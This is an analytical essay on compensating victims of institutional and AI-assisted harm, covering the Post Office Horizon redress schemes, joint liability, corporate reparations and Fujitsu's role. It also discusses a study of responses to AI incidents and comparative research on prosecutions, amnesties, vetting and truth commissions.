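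Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and its victims have several compensation schemes. The business department's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that the schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants by that date. This included £387 million paid through two schemes to people with convictions, and about £704 million in fixed sums to more than 9,300 people with shortfalls. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026) reports that by October the total had passed £1.7 billion and claimants had settled 87 per cent of claims. Subpostmasters have until summer 2027 to apply.

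Most of this money came late. The government's *Post Office GLO Scheme to close following successful delivery* puts payments since summer 2024 at more than six times everything paid before. The main scheme for shortfalls had received only 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021. It has since accepted 12,192 late claims, so five in every six would have failed if the Post Office had enforced its first deadline. A January 2024 television drama about the scandal and the offer of £75,000 two months later probably persuaded many of the late claimants to apply. The government should expect some victims to miss the new deadline as well.

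Official targets for speed also leave out part of the wait. The department aims to make a first offer on 90 per cent of appeals within 40 working days of receiving a full claim, and it had managed 88 per cent by the end of July. But only 120 of the 527 appellants who had passed the eligibility checks had submitted a full claim. The other 400 or so, who may have been waiting for documents or expert reports, do not count towards the target.

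In both Australia and Britain, victims agreed to a first settlement before they knew how much officials had concealed. Asian Trader's *horizon scandal redress schemes near closure* reports that the Post Office paid £57.75 million in 2019 to end the case brought by 555 subpostmasters, and that most of it went to legal costs. That settlement was supposed to be final, but the government later opened a new scheme for members of the group without convictions. The scheme had paid £235 million by July 2026. Robodebt's second settlement likewise followed new evidence from the Royal Commission. Quick settlements help people in debt, but they should let victims reopen their claims if an inquiry later finds that the other side hid something important.

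The British government has also announced a redress scheme for close relatives of subpostmasters and a programme of face-to-face apologies. The scheme will take cases with limited or lost evidence (*New redress scheme announced for relatives of postmasters*).

### The case for an independent body

The Post Office still runs the main shortfall scheme, so people it once accused of owing money have to persuade it that they did not. The British parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, considers this a basic mistake. Its report *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), published in September, covers Horizon along with schemes for victims of infected blood, members of the Windrush generation whom the government wrongly treated as illegal immigrants, and LGBT veterans.

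In the committee's survey, 76 per cent of respondents said they found claiming distressing or retraumatising. More than half thought the requests for evidence were unreasonable or too difficult, and more than half had not received regular updates on their claim. Delay was the most common complaint. These percentages may overstate how common such experiences are, since people with a bad experience have more reason to answer a survey. They are still a serious warning, particularly because people in very different schemes made the same complaints.

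The committee wants a permanent independent body to design and run all government compensation schemes. Victims would no longer have to deal with the organisation that harmed them, and staff would not have to invent each scheme from scratch. The government had promised a substantive statement on the idea by summer 2026, but had not made one when the committee reported.

Making the body independent would not solve everything. Germany's forced-labour programme used outside organisations and asked for little proof, yet Baldi notes that many claimants found the process slow, distressing and demeaning. An independent body that asked for ten-year-old bank statements would upset people just as the Post Office does. It would also need the Post Office's records, and the Treasury would still decide how much it could spend. The committee's strongest argument is therefore experience, since a permanent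 staff would know from earlier schemes that first deadlines are too short and that many people will accept a fixed sum.

An independent body would have less to do if departments refunded people automatically, as Australia did. If the benefits department can identify the 2,000 mistaken demands and the payments that followed, nobody should have to apply to get their money back. Only people who lost more than they paid would need to make a claim.

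### Joint liability when one party cannot pay

Suppose a faulty tool causes losses of £100 million. A court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the vendor, 30 per cent to the company that installed the tool and 20 per cent to the government department that used it. The vendor then goes bankrupt and can pay nothing.

If each party owes only its own share (several liability), the installer pays £30 million, the department pays £20 million, and the victims lose the other £50 million. Under joint and several liability, victims can demand the whole sum from any of the parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. The installer and the department divide the vendor's £50 million in proportion to their own shares, three to two, so the installer pays £30 million + £30 million = £60 million and the department pays £20 million + £20 million = £40 million.

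| Rule | Vendor | Installer | Department | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its share | £0 | £30 million | £20 million | £50 million |
| Joint liability for all | £0 | £60 million | £40 million | £100 million |
| Joint liability only for parties with at least 25 per cent | £0 | £80 million | £20 million | £100 million |

Joint liability seems unfair to the department, which pays twice its share and would pay five times its share if the installer went bankrupt too. The rule also encourages victims to sue whoever has the most money, however small its part in the harm. But somebody has to bear the missing £50 million, and the victims are the only people who had no part in causing the loss. The department chose to deal with the vendor and, unlike its customers and claimants, could have checked the vendor's finances or insisted on insurance.

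Some American states compromise by imposing joint liability only on parties above a certain share of fault. The last row of the table shows a weakness in this. The installer, with 30 per cent of the responsibility, pays four times as much as the department, with 20 per cent, and a small change in the court's estimate of either share could move tens of millions of pounds. Requiring vendors to carry insurance is a better solution because the others are then less likely to have to cover a missing share.

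English courts generally apply joint liability when several parties have caused the same damage. The claimant must still prove that each party they sue is legally liable, so joint liability does not help someone who cannot prove a case against anyone. The share of compensation a court assigns to each liable party need not match that party's moral blame.

The state is often the only party able to pay. Christmas and Castellanos Forero describe the aftermath of a 2009 stadium massacre in Guinea, where a court convicted the perpetrators but victims received no compensation because the perpetrators had no money. The experts at the seminar they report on argued that states must pay in such cases. The best arrangement for victims is for the state to pay them promptly and then recover what it can from everyone else responsible, including companies. If the state never recovers the money, taxpayers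 pay the companies' share, and the companies have less reason to be careful next time.

### What companies have paid

Companies that contributed to mass abuses have seldom paid their victims much. Baldi's review covers several truth commissions that wanted businesses to fund reparations. South Africa's commission proposed a wealth tax, a levy on company income and a one-off contribution from listed companies of 1 per cent of their market value. The government imposed none of these and instead set up a voluntary Business Trust with the private sector. Most of the trust's R1.2 billion went to areas such as tourism, education and public works. Similar proposals in Liberia, Sierra Leone and East Timor also failed. Baldi attributes this to companies' power to withhold investment from governments that badly need it.

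Rwanda required businesses to pay into a fund for needy survivors of the genocide, whether or not they had done anything wrong. A 1998 law set annual minimums from 10,000 Rwandan francs for a retailer to 100,000 for a manufacturer. A new law dropped the requirement ten years later.

Companies have paid more when they faced lawsuits. Swiss banks agreed to a $1.25 billion settlement in 1998. With later additions, it had paid nearly $1.29 billion to about 458,400 people by 2020. German companies contributed to the forced-labour fund partly because they feared American lawsuits and boycotts. In return, the American government promised to help protect them from further lawsuits over the Nazi era. It is still unclear how many companies contributed to the German half of the fund.

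Even then, the companies usually avoided admitting liability. German companies called their payments humanitarian. Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary, accused of helping the military dictatorship persecute the company's workers, agreed in 2020 to pay R$36.3 million under an agreement that described the money as a donation. Only R$16.8 million of it went to individual former employees. Victims who accept such terms get money but no admission of liability, and they often give up the right to sue.

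Criminal fines help victims even less, because the money normally goes to the state. In 2022 the cement company Lafarge agreed to pay American authorities about $778 million in fines and forfeited assets for supporting armed groups in Syria, including the Islamic State. Baldi found no sign that any of it had gone to Syrian victims. A Paris court convicted Lafarge in April 2026 and made it jointly liable with four former executives for a customs fine of €4.57 million, which also goes to the state. The defendants said they would appeal.

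Colombia has had more success with land. Its courts have ordered businesses to return land in more than 200 cases where the businesses could not show they had acquired it in good faith. The law puts the burden of proof on the business, which helps displaced farmers, who rarely have documents. Land also can't be moved abroad, and returning it gives the farmers back what they lost.

#### Fujitsu's contribution

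Fujitsu, which built and maintained Horizon, is in a similar position to the companies in Baldi's review. It accepts a moral obligation to contribute to compensation but has not committed to a sum. In a joint statement from March 2025, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the company and the British government agreed to take their talks forward before the inquiry finished. The Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026) records that MPs questioned Fujitsu's European director, Paul Patterson, about it in January 2026. In June the committee urged the company to make an interim payment immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. A November headline in *Computer Weekly* suggested that a decision was close, but no payment appears to have followed by early December.

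Ten per cent of the compensation paid so far would be about £170 million. Fujitsu's parent company has put £360 million into its British business since 2024, according to DIGIT. Fujitsu says that money is unrelated to the talks, and it went to strengthen the subsidiary's finances, so it is not available to pay victims. But the investment suggests that the group could afford a substantial interim payment.

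Fujitsu has also continued to earn money from the state. In January 2024 it promised not to bid for new government work until the inquiry ended, with exceptions including work for existing customers. City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal* lists contracts it has since won, including one worth £300 million from the tax authority. The Post Office agreed to pay £41 million to keep using Horizon until March 2027 (Sledge, 2025, *'Sums this country up'*).

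The inquiry will help to establish how responsibility divides between Fujitsu, the Post Office and the government, so it is reasonable to wait for it before setting the final amount. But the wait is a poor reason for Fujitsu to pay nothing in the meantime, because an interim payment could count towards whatever it eventually owes. The government has less leverage than the lawyers who sued the German and Swiss companies, because it is relying on a moral obligation while still depending on Fujitsu's services.

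### Redress after AI incidents

Horizon's victims have at least had a large public compensation programme, but most people harmed by AI do not get one. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The researchers defined ten types of action from 200 incidents that had led to some substantial response. They then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to identify which actions followed each of the 1,060 incidents.

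| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible, including denials | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit or legal complaint | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the AI's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
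| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Those responsible made a public statement about eight times as often as victims received compensation. Payments ranged from the €3,800 a Milan court ordered Google to pay over damaging autocomplete suggestions to settlements worth millions of dollars. Xiao and colleagues give a figure of 15 per cent for "remedy", but this combines compensation with penalties, most of which are fines that go to regulators.

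The 6 per cent figure is uncertain. The model's coding of which actions had occurred matched that of human coders 87 per cent of the time, and errors distort the figures for rare actions most. If the model had wrongly recorded compensation in 3 per cent of the incidents without any, about 30 of the 65 cases would be false. The figure may also be too low, because companies often settle in secret, many of the lawsuits had not finished, and some incidents may not have caused a loss that money could repair. The study is good evidence that publicly reported compensation is rare, but it cannot show what proportion of people who deserved compensation received it.

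Reparations are rare, perhaps partly because victims cannot tell which company to ask. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem in AI supply chains, where one company's product depends on models and data from others. It distinguishes between stopping a harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it in future. Each requires a remedy that is technically and legally possible, and the parties who must act have to agree to it or be pressured into accepting it.

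In one invented example, a hospital uses one AI tool to transcribe doctors' notes and another to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription tool worse at understanding certain accents, so the notes contain errors and the sepsis tool misses high-risk patients. The hospital blames the sepsis tool's maker, which may not know that the transcription company exists.

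What happens next depends on how the market is divided among suppliers. If one large company supplies everything, it can find and fix the fault more easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault, and the hospital cannot easily switch suppliers. If one company makes all the AI models and another runs the patient records, the records company may notice that the notes have changed. If there are many small suppliers, the hospital can change its sepsis tool and has a better chance of a refund, but patients remain in danger if the new tool reads the same faulty notes.

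Hopkins and colleagues reason from an imagined case, so they do not show how often any of this happens, but they do show why joint liability would be only a partial answer for AI. A patient could collect the full loss from any liable company, but would first have to trace the missed warning to a software change the hospital had never heard of. Requiring suppliers to tell one another about updates and keep the old versions would make it possible to trace the cause.

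## What comparative studies show and how far they apply to AI-assisted harm

Governments often justify prosecutions, inquiries, reforms and reparations by saying they make the harm less likely to happen again. Political scientists have tested this by comparing dozens of countries after war or dictatorship. Most of their studies measure violence by governments, so they are only indirect evidence about harm from a faulty AI tool.

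### Prosecutions and repression

In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, Kim and Sikkink (2010) studied 100 countries that had moved towards democracy, emerged from civil war or become independent since 1974. They scored repression from 0 to 8, based on how common torture, unlawful killing, disappearances and political imprisonment were. For each year from 1980 to 2004, they recorded whether any official faced prosecution for such abuses, counting arrests and indictments even without a conviction.

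Countries with prosecutions were less repressive, after allowing for differences such as wealth, population and civil war. In a draft of the article, Sikkink and Kim (2009) estimated that starting prosecutions lowered a country's score by 0.16 points in the first year. The effect then grew, because each year's repression depends partly on the year before. If a measure lowers the score by b at once, and a fraction a of each year's score carries over to the next, the total effect is

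b / (1 − a).

Their figures imply that a is about 0.56. Twenty years with prosecutions lowered the score by 0.34 immediately and by 0.34/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.78, in the long run. They compare the long-run figure with the 1.12 points that separate the harshest dictatorship from the fullest democracy. But the 1.12 appears to be an immediate effect, so it is fairer to compare it with 0.34.

Truth commissions lowered the score by 0.19 immediately and 0.43 in the long run. Since commissions punish nobody, Sikkink and Kim infer that trials work partly by showing officials what society condemns, and not only by frightening them. They found no sign that prosecutions made repression worse during civil wars, which some critics had predicted. In a later article, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012), Kim and Sikkink found that prosecutions were especially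 effective in deterring torture.

### Amnesties and combinations of measures

Olsen, Payne and Reiter thought that the combination of measures mattered more than any one of them. Their *Transitional justice in the world, 1970-2007* presented a database of trials, truth commissions, amnesties, reparations and lustration. In *The Justice balance* (2010), they found that no single measure reliably improved human rights and democracy, and that truth commissions used alone were associated with worse results. Trials combined with amnesties were associated with improvement, with or without truth commissions. They reasoned that trials hold some people to account while amnesties reassure others who might overthrow the new government.

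The same three researchers later worked with Sikkink and others to test this idea on better data. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. It counted individual prosecutions and amnesty laws instead of recording only whether a country had any. Ten prosecutions improved a country's protection from the four abuses by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 8, so a country would need about 34 to gain one point, which could be the difference between frequent and occasional torture. Ten guilty verdicts improved protection by about 0.6 points. The outbreak of a civil war reduced it by about 1.4 points.

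Amnesties had no clear effect on those abuses, but each additional amnesty law was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points in civil and political rights, such as free speech and fair elections. Trials and amnesties did not work better together, and if anything, each prosecution helped slightly less in countries with more amnesties. The study also found no evidence that prosecutions set off mass killings in the short term.

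The newest analysis, reported in Open Global Rights' *New trends in transitional justice*, is less favourable to amnesties. In it, prosecutions, truth commissions and reparations were all associated with less violent repression in new or struggling democracies, but amnesties improved neither human rights nor political participation. The analysis uses a database covering every country from 1970 to 2020, which Dancy, Thoms and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database*.

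The researchers also looked at whether fighting resumed in 99 countries that had been through civil war. After ten years of peace, the risk of renewed war was about 25 per cent lower in a country that had held ten trials than in a similar country that had held none (for example, 15 per cent instead of 20 per cent). Reparations had a weaker link with lasting peace, and truth commissions and amnesties had none. But prosecutions were also associated with more political polarisation and more restrictions on civil society groups.

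### Vetting and purges

Bates, Cinar and Nalepa (2020), in *Accountability by Numbers*, thought that earlier studies had found little effect from vetting because they had confused it with purges. A purge removes a whole section of an institution, while vetting examines individuals. Their database covers 84 countries between 1946 and 2016 and records each step towards a measure, such as a new law, and each step back, such as a court ruling against it. They calculate how severe a country's vetting was as

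P / (P + R + 1),

where P is the number of steps forward and R the number of steps back. A country that passed a vetting law and saw its highest court uphold it would score 2/3. If parliament later narrowed the law, the score would fall to 2/4. The formula counts legal steps and not dismissals, so a law that removed five people could score the same as one that removed 5,000.

They measured outcomes by experts' ratings of how far political power depends on wealth and social position, on the theory that vetting stops the old elite from buying its way back into power. Moving from 0 to 1 in severity improved this rating by 0.67 points for vetting, 0.54 for purges and 0.12 for truth commissions. Only the vetting result was statistically significant, but the gap between vetting and purges is much smaller than the margin of error on either figure, so the results don't show that vetting works better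 than purges.

Vetting of secret collaborators also had a larger estimated effect (0.61) than vetting of people whose role was already known (0.18). Bates and colleagues attribute this to blackmail, because whoever holds proof of a politician's secret past can demand favours until somebody publishes it. A vendor could have similar power over a benefits manager if it kept emails proving the manager knew the tool's error rate.

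### Why the studies disagree

Countries choose their own measures, so a measure may look effective because it is common in countries that were already improving. The Auschwitz Institute (2020), which works to prevent mass atrocities, found that countries with truth commissions scored 2.93 points higher on a standard 21-point scale of democracy than those without. The difference was 5.22 points where the commissions were legitimate. But democratic governments are more likely to set up a legitimate commission, so much of the difference may have existed beforehand.

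Dancy and colleagues tried to address this by comparing countries with similar earlier abuses, similarly independent courts and neighbours that had held similar numbers of trials. This is an improvement, but it cannot correct for factors nobody measured, such as a new president's determination to control the police.

Researchers also count the measures differently. One database lists no lustration in Romania, while another lists two instances of vetting there. Argentina had more than 200 human rights cases in progress in 2008, but Sikkink and Kim would have recorded the year the same way with only one. Researchers also disagree about which bodies count as truth commissions. *What is a Truth Commission and Why Does it Matter?* finds more than 70 possible cases and attributes some of the inconsistent results to this disagreement.

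The human rights scores are imperfect too. Each of the four abuses gets only 0, 1 or 2 points, so a government could cut torture from thousands of cases to hundreds without changing its score. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors have become stricter over the decades, which can hide improvement. In the 2010 study, both the repression scores and most of the information on prosecutions came from the American State Department's annual reports. Sikkink and Kim got similar results with a scale that also drew on Amnesty International's reports, which makes it less likely that the shared source explains their findings.

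Two findings hold up fairly well despite these problems. Prosecutions are associated with somewhat less violent repression, and they do not usually provoke mass violence. Both findings hold across different databases and methods, though Sikkink worked on all the main studies that support them, so the studies are less independent than they look. The evidence on amnesties and on the best combination of measures is too inconsistent to guide a government. Depending on the study, truth commissions appear to help, to do harm, or to make no difference to whether war resumes. The result for vetting rests on one study.

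Researchers in the field have grown more confident, but partly because there are more studies of the same kind. A 2010 review summarised by GSDRC found little reliable evidence that trials or truth commissions had any effect, good or bad. By February 2026, country-level research had largely found positive links, according to Peters and Esala's *Accountability for Atrocities Evidence Brief #6*. The randomised trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of countries choosing their own measures, but it tested village ceremonies rather than national policy.

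### Differences between mass violence and AI-assisted harm

None of these estimates applies directly to Australia, Britain or the Netherlands. Sikkink and Kim left out established democracies, noting that no theory explained why prosecutions would improve protections that were already strong. The outcome measures do not fit either, because repression scores cover torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment, not false debts. Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, could have billed ten times as many people without changing Australia's score.

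The explanations for the findings may still apply to AI-assisted harm, depending on how it differs from mass violence. The table gives a judgement on how each difference affects the case for each measure.

| Difference | Prosecution | Inquiry | Institutional reform | Reparations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime has fallen | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| The institution still operates | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger, except for removing staff | Mixed |
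| Few people intended harm | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Little change |
| Foreign companies hold the evidence | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Individual losses are small | Weaker | Stronger | Little change | Stronger |
| Digital records exist | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |

The main argument for amnesties after a dictatorship is that generals who fear trial may seize power again. Benefits officials and Post Office managers pose no such threat, so a stable government can prosecute them with much less risk, and it can usually afford to compensate their victims. But it lacks the change of regime that lets new leaders open the files and replace officials. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt began only after an election had brought the opposition to power.

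After communism, East Germany dissolved the Stasi, its secret police, and the ministry that took over the buildings rehired none of the staff. Britain's Post Office continues to operate because the country still needs post offices. An institution that survives keeps control of its files and can pay for lawyers, which makes prosecutions and inquiries harder. It can also pay compensation, but victims may have to ask for it from the people who harmed them. Reform becomes more urgent because the institution is still making decisions.

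Removing staff is harder. Bates and colleagues, discussing former regimes, point out that a new leader who dismisses everyone with experience loses their expertise, while one who keeps them depends on people whose aims may differ. If only six people in the benefits department understand the risk tool, and all six hid its errors, the department may need to keep some of them until others have learned to run it.

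Intent matters because deterrence assumes that people choose to do harm. Dancy and colleagues say that deterrence applies mainly to violence that leaders use deliberately to stay in power. A caseworker who does not know that a demand is mistaken is not choosing to harm anyone, so a penalty can at most encourage more careful checking. Sikkink and Kim cite research on ordinary crime which found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. A modest penalty that usually follows carelessness should therefore work better than a prison sentence that almost never does. Reform can also make mistakes less likely without proof of anyone's guilt, and people who meant no harm have less reason to hide what they know from an inquiry.

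In JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, the legal scholar Louis Perez expects targeting errors like the one in Minab to become harder to excuse if they happen more often, since knowingly using a flawed system could imply an indirect intent to harm civilians. An inquiry into one scandal can therefore help prosecutors in the next, because officials who have read its report can no longer say they did not know about the flaw.

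When a foreign company holds the evidence, investigators may need its engineers as well as its documents. Perez notes that private firms have most of the technical expertise behind military AI. Making a foreign company pay is also harder. Reform helps because a government can insist on access to logs before it buys a tool, while the company still wants the contract.

One advantage for prosecutors may be that trials in one country can deter abuses in others. Sikkink and Kim found that repression was lower in countries that had held prosecutions, and lower by about the same amount in countries that had held none but had four or more neighbours with prosecutions. They suggest that officials learn from trials abroad. A company that sells one tool in 20 countries has a more direct reason to learn, because the same managers answer for all its sales. A penalty in one country could lead them to fix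 the tool everywhere, although they might instead stop selling it in the country that punished them.

Prosecutors look for grave crimes, so they are less likely to act when each victim loses little, even when the total harm is large. A mistaken charge of £40 to each of a million people adds up to £40 million, and an inquiry can establish that total even if no victim thinks £40 is worth suing over.

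Reparations also come closer to being adequate when the harm is a modest sum of money. Murphy argues that compensation after mass violence should not aim simply to return victims to their earlier position, because that position was often unjust. In South Africa, this would have meant returning them to life under apartheid. Someone wrongly billed £40 usually does want to be returned to their earlier position, and a refund with interest largely does this. A refund is not nearly enough for someone who lost a home or fell ill because of a false debt.

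Digital records could help with all four measures. Murphy explains that prosecutors of mass atrocities often depend on witnesses who may be unable to give dates, distances or locations. In a case about the destruction of historic sites in Timbuktu, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court combined satellite images, photographs and videos on a digital platform. Investigators of an AI tool could start with much better evidence, such as the exact time of each approval and a list of everyone who received a demand. The same list could be used to send refunds, and later logs would show whether reform had reduced the errors. But Murphy warns that because digital evidence is easy to fake, governments have a new way to dismiss real evidence. Investigators therefore need copies that the accused organisation cannot alter.

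### The parallel with climate harm

Climate change is an even harder test of extending transitional justice beyond war and dictatorship. Billions of people contribute to it, mostly by lawful acts, and much of the damage falls on people in other countries. Brankovic and Sontag (2026), in *Transformative Transitional Justice and Climate Action*, argue that existing climate institutions contain parts of all four kinds of measure. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, can help establish the truth. Lawsuits can provide accountability. International funding for loss and damage can support reparations, despite rules that limit claims for liability and compensation. Preventing further warming can help guarantee that the harm does not recur.

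The scientific reports are the most useful model for AI. They can establish that emissions cause warming without tracing the damage on a particular farm to a particular power station. An expert body could similarly establish that a certain kind of risk score misjudges people with irregular earnings, before any court had traced a particular mistaken demand to such a score. This would help claimants who cannot afford their own experts, and make it harder for other vendors to claim they did not know about the problem. Loss and damage funding is a less attractive model. It may get money to victims sooner by leaving liability aside, but it does not establish who was legally responsible for their losses.

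Brankovic and Sontag also argue that prevention can be a form of justice if it acknowledges the harm and commits people to structural change. If no public admission were required, any company could describe an ordinary software update as justice. A vendor that quietly corrects its tool protects future claimants but does nothing for the 2,000 people already billed.

The climate proposal is an argument, not evidence of results. It draws on two case studies, from Nkhulambe in Malawi and Bangsamoro in the Philippines. Only the Malawian case is much of a test of transitional justice without a war, because Bangsamoro is still in a political transition after armed conflict. In one respect, transitional justice should be easier to extend to AI-assisted harm than to climate harm, because the benefits department can list everyone it billed, whereas nobody could identify all the people harmed by one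 power station.

### Whether the extension empties the concept

If transitional justice covers torture, carbon emissions and mistaken benefit demands, the term may come to mean little more than dealing with something that went wrong. The best support for this objection comes from Murphy, who argues that all societies have some inequality and official wrongdoing, but that in a transitional society they are so pervasive that they put the legitimacy of the whole political order in doubt. A society with more limited problems needs reform, not a transformation of how citizens and officials deal with one another. A faulty risk score is normally one of these more limited problems.

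The objection has practical consequences. South Africa, Colombia and Rwanda accepted leniency or simpler trials to end a conflict or to deal with more suspects than their courts could try. A company or ministry that described its own scandal as a case for transitional justice could ask for the same leniency without facing either problem.

Those who favour the extension can reply that the field has already moved beyond its original cases. The Auschwitz Institute notes in a second report (2020) that countries with no political transition now use the field's methods, and Brankovic and Sontag point to democracies addressing the legacies of colonialism and slavery. Murphy also accepts that a settled democracy can become a transitional society. These examples show that the field's boundary is not fixed, but they do not establish that the field covers a benefits scandal.

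A better reply is that some of the difficulties are shared even if the label does not fit. Murphy points out that a state implicated in wrongdoing cannot claim to judge it as a neutral party. The Australian government had the same problem when it had to investigate its own debt scheme, although nobody doubted its general right to govern. Independent inquiries, simple claims programmes and individual vetting help with that problem in peacetime as well as after a war.

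The objection therefore applies to the label and to leniency, but not to the methods. The benefits department could take testimony from thousands of people, as South Africa did, but it would not have to offer amnesty to the officials who harmed them.
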